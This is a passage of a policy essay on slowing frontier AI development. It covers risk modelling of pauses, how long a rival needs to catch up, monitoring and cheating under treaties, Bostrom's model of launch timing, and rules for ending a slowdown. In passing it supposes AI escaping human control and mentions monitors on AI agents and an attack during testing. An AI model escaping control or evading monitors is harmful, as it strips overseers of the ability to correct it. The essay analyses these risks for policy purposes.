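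The effect of less productive safety research than expected depends on the type of slowdown. Under a ceiling, development has to wait until the hazard is low enough, so less productive research means a longer delay. In Gan's simulations, a ceiling that delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity would delay it by 25 months at half that productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. At half the assumed productivity, the ceiling would also raise the total risk by about seven percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for many more months.

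With minimum compute shares of 25% for safety and 7.7% for capability research, the delay is 12 months however productive the safety research is, but the effect on risk varies. The risk falls by about 59 percentage points if safety research is as productive as assumed, and by 15 if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieved nothing, the risk would rise by about five points. A government that worries most about a rival may therefore prefer minimum shares, since it knows in advance how much of its lead they will use.

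### How long a rival would need

The AI Futures Project estimates that the best American models are four to eight months ahead of China's. Fist and colleagues estimate about eight months, the top of that range. If American development stopped completely, the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered.

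*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains how catching up can take longer than the length of the lead. The follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader. Once the leader stops, copying slows because less remains to copy, and eventually the follower has to rely on its own slower research. In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind, and copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. The follower then needs 12 months to catch up.

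The estimate of a year therefore depends on how much China copies. In a simplified version of the model, a lead of eight months implies that copying accounts for 58% of China's progress, and a lead of four months implies 94%. If China copied nothing and kept pace by its own research, a six-month lead would last only six months. A slowdown would probably use up the lead sooner than estimated if Chinese companies do most of their own research.

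A single company has much less time, because its lead over American competitors may be only a few weeks or months. An agreement or law that covered every American company would remove that limit, and the time available would then depend on the US lead over China, which is longer.

The next table applies Gan's formulas to different leads, with the same ceiling. It shows how productive safety research would need to be, as a percentage of the productivity Gan assumed.

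| Lead | Needed by any plan | Needed by learning first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 132% |
| 3 months | 82% | 111% |
| 6 months | 72% | 91% |
| 12 months | 57% | 69% |
| 24 months | 41% | 48% |
| 36 months | 32% | 37% |

If safety research is as productive as assumed, learning first requires a lead of at least about four and a half months. A company with a three-month lead would come close to keeping both promises this way, but would fall short. With a lead of two or three years, the plan would work even if safety research were half as productive as assumed. A long lead is valuable partly because it allows for mistakes about how productive safety research will be.

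Governments can also try to lengthen the lead. Gan calculates that if better security halved the rate of copying, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, for example by restricting its access to chips, would lengthen the 12 months to 13.5. The AI Futures Project argues that racing ahead with poor security may gain nothing, since China could obtain the most capable models soon after American companies built them. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered most.

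However, a lead does not protect anyone from the rival's AI. If both countries race in Gan's scenario, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, it falls to 29%. But this assumes the danger ends everywhere once the leader finishes, perhaps because its AI can defend against the rival's. If the rival carries on and the danger continues, the risk is 94% with the pause and 99% without it.

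A ceiling can make the world less safe even if it makes the leading country safer. It slows development most near the end, when models are most dangerous, so a rival that knows much less about safety has time to catch up. In Gan's simulation, the ceiling cuts the risk posed by the leader's own development from 75% to 65%, but raises the risk for the world from 80% to 97%.

### Why the rival's catch-up time shrinks during a pause

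An agreement with the rival would avoid this problem, but the longer it lasted, the less time there would be to respond to cheating. Suppose that both countries stop improving their models while the follower is six months behind, but both keep adding chips, perhaps to serve customers. If the follower secretly resumes research after two years, it has 16 times as much compute as it had at the start. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's research would go four times as fast as it did before, while the leader's models would not have improved.

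| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.7 times |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 2.1 times |

Inspection rules that are good enough at the start of a pause can fail later. If inspectors took ten months to discover cheating that began on the first day, the leader would still have two months to respond. If the cheating began a year into the pause, the follower would already have overtaken the leader by the time inspectors discovered it.

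Gan also asks how long both countries would want to keep such an agreement. Each would rather pause together than race, but each would gain most by advancing secretly while the other waited. Monitoring has to deter cheating without burdening either country more than the agreement benefits it. In Gan's example, this is possible only while a cheating follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. The catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, so these conditions would not last through a two-year pause.

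The 18.9-month figure depends on invented values for each country's gains and the cost of monitoring. Halving the monitoring cost would extend the agreement to at least 31.8 months, while doubling it would make an agreement impossible from the start. A shared commitment to equal safety research would extend the agreement to 25.5 months by making cooperation safer. Closer rivals would have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

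Limiting new chips would help too. If neither country's compute grew, the catch-up time would not shrink during the pause. It would also be longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes the follower keeps adding chips while it catches up. A treaty that counts chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, could include such a limit. AI companies would lose a lot of business, but there would be fewer idle chips for a sudden race when the treaty ended.

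### The dispute over a year or two

The people who most want a slowdown disagree about how long it has to be. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the right choices can make it very small. He also argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. So Amodei thinks a useful slowdown can begin without China signing an agreement, although he wants governments to seek one.

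Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

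Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects slowing down as an alternative to stopping. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 km/h after reading about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. Over six more generations of models, such waiting periods would add up to only 84 days.

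Gan's figures help explain why Amodei and Lifland can disagree so much about how much time is needed. The table shows the total risk that remains if there is a pause at the start of the period, assuming for simplicity that compute stops growing during the pause and development then follows its original path.

| Length of pause | 5% of compute on safety | 55% of compute on safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | Not applicable |
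| 1 year | 40% | 15% |
| 2 years | 18% | 3% |
| 5 years | 3% | 1% |

A year or two would greatly reduce the risk in every case, as Amodei says. But a 40% or even a 15% risk of losing control of AI is not very small, and reducing it to 3% would take about five years at the usual level of safety work. The amount of safety research matters as much as the length of the pause. One year with 55% of compute on safety reduces the risk slightly more than two years with 5%.

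These figures assume that each month of research removes the same share of the remaining danger. HIV vaccine research did not progress that way, and alignment may not either. If a tenth of the original danger came from problems that the research could not solve, no pause would bring the total risk below about 13%. Someone who expects such problems has reason to want a much longer halt than the table suggests, or one with no fixed end.

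The AI Futures Project describes a longer slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They continue development under the agreement until AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, then pause until 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and check data centres, and companies can train models only in audited data centres. Companies also must publish all their AI research, not only their safety research.

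A five-year pause, more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or limits on new chips. The AI Futures Project recognises that idle chips could cause a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would presumably let each side ensure that the other lost its chips too.

Negotiating a treaty would take time. The AI Futures Project expects agreeing on auditors to be much harder for the two governments than for one. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips at first. Even the Montreal Protocol took 28 months, so a one- or two-year slowdown by the United States alone could end before any treaty existed.

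The group still thinks the United States should start with a domestic slowdown. China might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI to be safe, and inspectors would gain experience they could use under a treaty. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again. By then the slowdown would have used up much of the American lead, which would be a serious loss if it had produced little safety research.

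Better evidence about how productive safety work is would narrow the dispute, and researchers could start collecting it before a slowdown. They could record how quickly a safety team reduces known failures in one generation of models, and how much of the improvement remains in the next. These records would show whether extra staff and compute speed up the work and whether safety knowledge still applies to a stronger model, which are two of the assumptions behind Gan's 17.2-month figure. The records would not directly measure the chance of catastrophe.

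## The cost of delay, when to begin and what should end it

Gan's model includes the danger from AI but not the people who would die while waiting for its benefits. About 62 million people die each year, and very advanced AI might save many of them. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs those deaths against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone.

### Bostrom's model

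Bostrom assumes a person-affecting view, in which only people alive now count. On this view extinction is bad because it kills them, and the loss of all later generations adds nothing to the harm. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation.

He assumes that without superintelligence, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk was below 97%. That threshold depends heavily on how many years success would add. If success raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the risk would have to be below 33%.

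Waiting is also possible, since safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| t | Best wait, in years | 9.4 |
| p | Chance that launching today would kill everyone | 50% |
| r | Rate at which safety research lowers that chance | 0.105, a fall of 10% a year |
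| m₀ | Yearly death rate before launch | 1/40, or 0.025 |
| m₁ | Yearly death rate after a successful launch | 1/1,400, or 0.0007 |

In the example, the part in square brackets is 2.68. Its natural logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by 0.105 gives a best wait of 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points, but the harm from ordinary deaths during that year would be about as large as that benefit. If the part in brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

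With the same starting risk of 50%, other rates of safety progress give these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting is pointless if safety research is very slow, because more people die during the wait than the lower risk would save. If research is very fast, most of the work is soon done and a long wait is unnecessary. When the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk starts above 19%.

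Most of the waits in this table are longer than a one or two year slowdown, although Bostrom presents his results as a case against long delays. Gan assumes a safety productivity that would lower the risk by about 64% a year. At roughly that rate and a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about three years.

The formula also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number, because most people alive today are not near death. At the real rate of about 0.75%, waiting a year when the risk is 50% would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by at least 0.3 percentage points, rather than the 1.2 that the formula implies.

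The best wait differs from person to person. In the example, it would be about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would probably shorten the wait.

### Why he would hurry first and pause later

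In a more detailed version of the model, the speed of safety research changes over time. Until the decisive AI system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones, so their progress is moderate. Once they have the system, they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several years, and very little after that.

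Suppose the finished system carries a 20% risk, a year of studying it halves that risk, and each later year removes only 5% of what remains. Using Bostrom's death rate, the ordinary deaths during each year of delay are equivalent to about two percentage points of risk. The first year lowers the risk by ten points, but the second lowers it by only half a point, so the best pause is about one year.

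In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is worth speeding up development to reach the point where the pause would begin sooner. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on being able to hold a finished system safely without launching it. But the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before any release, and someone could steal a model that a company was holding back. Bostrom considers a world that gets more dangerous at this stage and finds that doubling the death rate shortens the best pause only modestly, though a greater danger would shorten it more. He also assumes that research moves quickly in the first months of a pause. A company with a lead of only a few weeks would need its rivals to agree to a pause before it could use those months.

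### The people the model leaves out

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when deciding about risks to all of humanity. If they count, the main downside of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts that chance at about 0.1% a year. If that figure replaces ordinary deaths in Bostrom's formula, and superintelligence is assumed to end all such dangers, the wait in the example grows from 9.4 years to about 38. It is doubtful that safety research could keep up its pace for the decades needed to justify that wait, but the fourfold increase comes entirely from counting future people.

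Carlsmith's own conclusion is less extreme. Using annual risks of 0.75% for individual death and 0.1% for other catastrophes, he estimates that delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this should be easy to achieve for at least a few years. The case for delay would be weaker if the world became more dangerous in the meantime, for example because AI had made biological weapons easier to build.

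The model leaves out other things that people value. It treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of half the population, although the survivors in the second case could rebuild. People may also want humanity to continue, or want to live in a world they can understand, even if it shortens their own lives. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he thinks it may roughly cancel out, since old people would wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people would hurry for their grandparents'.

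Bostrom has told critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that he wanted to find out what it implies. In a 2003 paper he took the opposite starting point, counting all future people, and found that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

### Slowing down early or late

Even someone who cares only about future people has to decide when a limited slowdown would do the most good. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues for slowing down during "critical windows", the periods shortly before a dangerous capability arrives. Alignment researchers could then study models very similar to the ones they fear, and they would have better AI assistants to help. Governments would have clearer evidence, and more people would take the problem seriously. A six-month pause long before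 the window would delay the window by six months without giving researchers more time inside it.

Gan tested a version of this argument. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the best time to start a 12-month pause is at the very beginning if safety research is equally productive throughout. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then, the best starting point moves to month 9.2. Starting then lowers the risk from 75% to 27%, only slightly better than the 30% from starting immediately.

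Those three percentage points have to be weighed against the risk of missing the right time to start. In the same scenario, AI takes 15 months to get halfway from automated coding to outperforming top experts, then covers the other half in three. A government that needed three months to agree on an order would miss the whole second half. When Gan adds a ceiling of 0.15 on the monthly hazard, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to aim for a window of about ten weeks.

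Waiting too long to pause also makes the pause more dangerous. At the start of Gan's scenario, a month of extra research removes about 0.119 from the total future hazard, while running the current model for that month adds only 0.002. With the usual amount of safety research, pausing after month 15.9 adds more hazard than it removes, because by then the current model is dangerous and little development remains for the extra research to make safer.

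Serial work, where each step has to wait for the last, is another reason to start early, because a slowdown delays only the dangers that have not yet arrived. Suppose that AI able to help build a biological weapon is 12 months away, AI able to escape human control is 24 months away, and a defence against both takes 24 months of work that nobody can speed up. A one-year slowdown that starts now delays the first danger to month 24 and the second to month 36, so the defence is ready in time for both. A one-year slowdown that starts in month 20 delays only the second, and people face the first for a year without the defence.

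Pausing too early and pausing too late both carry political risks. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. But a government that waits for clear evidence must then pass a law, hire inspectors and negotiate with rivals while models improve at their fastest. Much other preparation, such as making masks and repairing software, does not require better models to study.

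A mild limit that a regulator can tighten avoids some of this guesswork. felipecalerof proposes an annual cap on the computing power each company uses for research and development, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs. The training limit alone would leave most research untouched, since final training runs use only about a tenth of research computing power. The cap could tighten automatically in response to measurements such as the share of computing power a company spends on automated research. One argument against building these powers early, also given in the essay, is that a government might use them where another tool would work better.

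### How long a pause should last

Gan finds that, among plans with a single pause after which development follows its original path, the lowest risk can always be achieved with either no pause or one that uses the whole lead. Research during the pause also makes the current model safer, so each extra month of waiting adds less danger than the one before. If a pause of some length lowers the risk, a longer one lowers it more.

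This result applies only to that group of plans. It leaves out deaths from ordinary causes, services lost to customers and the possibility that researchers run out of easy problems. Bostrom includes deaths and slowing research progress, which is why he gets pauses of intermediate length. Using the whole lead also leaves no margin for error in estimating it.

### Faster progress after a pause

During a pause, companies can keep buying chips and finding cheaper ways to train models. When the pause ends, they can use all these chips and methods at once. Researchers call this build-up an overhang.

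In Gan's scenario, a company that pauses for a year has four times as much computing power at the end. If it goes back to spending half of it on capability research, it makes up part of the lost time. A 12-month pause at the start delays the final model by only 5.2 months. The same formula gives a delay of 9.3 months for a pause that starts in month 12, because there is less time left to catch up. A one-year pause can therefore add much less than a year for safety work before the most dangerous models arrive.

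In Gan's model, catching up after a pause can lower the risk in the unusual case where safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start reduces the total risk by almost five percentage points, because the company later rushes through the dangerous models and spends less time running them. If the pause begins after month 12.8, it raises the risk, because the danger of running the current model for an extra year outweighs this gain.

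That small benefit depends on the assumption that training a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. Faster training is probably more dangerous, because staff have less time to test each model and the rest of society has less time to adapt. If the danger rises more than in proportion to speed, faster progress after even an early pause could make things worse.

An overhang also makes a pause harder to enforce. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects these efficiency gains to slow if fewer people work on them, though automated research could speed them up.

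A long slowdown might reduce the build-up even without a limit on new chips, since companies that expect to train fewer models have less reason to order chips. Governments could also control the restart, which is probably easier than limiting chips. Gan's plan of learning first avoids the sudden jump by resuming capability research with a much smaller share of computing power. A slowdown law could set a similar limit and raise it in steps, so that slow development follows a pause rather than a race.

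### What should end a slowdown

A slowdown could end on a fixed date, when certain tasks are complete, when the risk falls below a threshold, or when scientists broadly agree that it is safe to continue.

| Rule | Advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Everyone can plan for it | The work may be unfinished, or finished early |
| Completed tasks | Companies have a reason to do the work | They may do it badly, or one task may prove impossible |
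| Risk threshold | It concerns the danger itself | Nobody can measure the risk accurately |
| Scientific consensus | No single company can declare success | It may never come, or may be wrong |

If a slowdown ends on a fixed date, a company can meet the rule just by waiting. The date still guards against a slowdown that continues because nobody bothers to end it.

A task list works best for jobs with a clear finish, such as moving hacking tests onto sealed networks or installing monitors on all AI agents. It works badly for research, because no one can reliably predict when research will succeed. If governments in 1984 had banned something until there was an HIV vaccine, the ban would still be in force. A list could also leave out the most important problem, and companies could then complete every item without solving it.

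A risk threshold requires tests that can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risk. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 10% risk would pass five in a row 59% of the time, one with a 20% risk 33% of the time, and one with an 80% risk almost never. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't show whether a fairly safe one is safe enough. They would still help, because developers could wait longer after failures and less after passes, which they couldn't do with a fixed date.

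A threshold can also fail to account for the cost of waiting. Suppose the limit is 1% and the risk has been stuck at 1.5% for three years. More delay would then achieve almost nothing, while people keep dying and rivals keep catching up. A more sensible rule would depend on how fast the risk is still falling as well as how high it is.

The best-known call for consensus is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It does not specify what share of scientists would have to agree or who would count them. Many of the relevant experts work for AI companies and have a financial interest in the answer, and a small group of sceptics could hold out indefinitely. Scientists can also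 agree and be wrong. Carlsmith thinks standards as high as formal proof or near-total agreement can mislead, because delay has dangers of its own.

Such a high standard makes more sense for superintelligence than for a one or two year slowdown. Companies could still build and sell weaker AI under a ban on superintelligence, so people would lose fewer of AI's benefits during a long wait than during a halt to all frontier development. Requiring consensus to end a one or two year slowdown would probably make it last much longer than planned.

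### The pause that never ends

Bostrom compares repeated postponement to deciding to swim, then hesitating at the edge of the cold water. Each time the launch date comes, waiting a little longer seems better. This could happen even if everyone reasoned consistently. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait another 20 years, each new set of leaders may postpone again. Competition would usually prevent this, but a single dominant country or a strong international body could keep postponing.

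Temporary measures have become permanent before. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the German government shut its oldest reactors for three months. They never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades, so the accident was not the only cause. Supporters of the phase-out would call the result a success, so people may disagree about whether a pause that becomes permanent has failed.

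The pause in genetic engineering ended differently. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous. The US government issued detailed rules in 1976. The scientists did not have to prove that all the research was safe before resuming any of it.

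Carlsmith favours something similar for AI. Developers would need approval for each more capable generation of models, rather than pausing once and then returning to full speed. The standards could change as researchers learned more or as an unapproved project caught up. felipecalerof would let companies earn a higher limit on research computing power by showing that they could manage faster progress safely, which would give them a commercial reason to do the safety work.

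Approval in stages still needs a rule for what happens when the people in charge cannot agree. A deadlock can make the slowdown permanent if it continues by default, or lead to the release of models that nobody has shown to be safe if it ends by default. A law could set different defaults for different steps. Limits on models similar to existing ones could expire unless the legislature renewed them, while a company would need explicit permission to let AI systems design their successors without human involvement. If one country slows down alone, competition from rivals that are catching up may end the slowdown regardless of the legal default.
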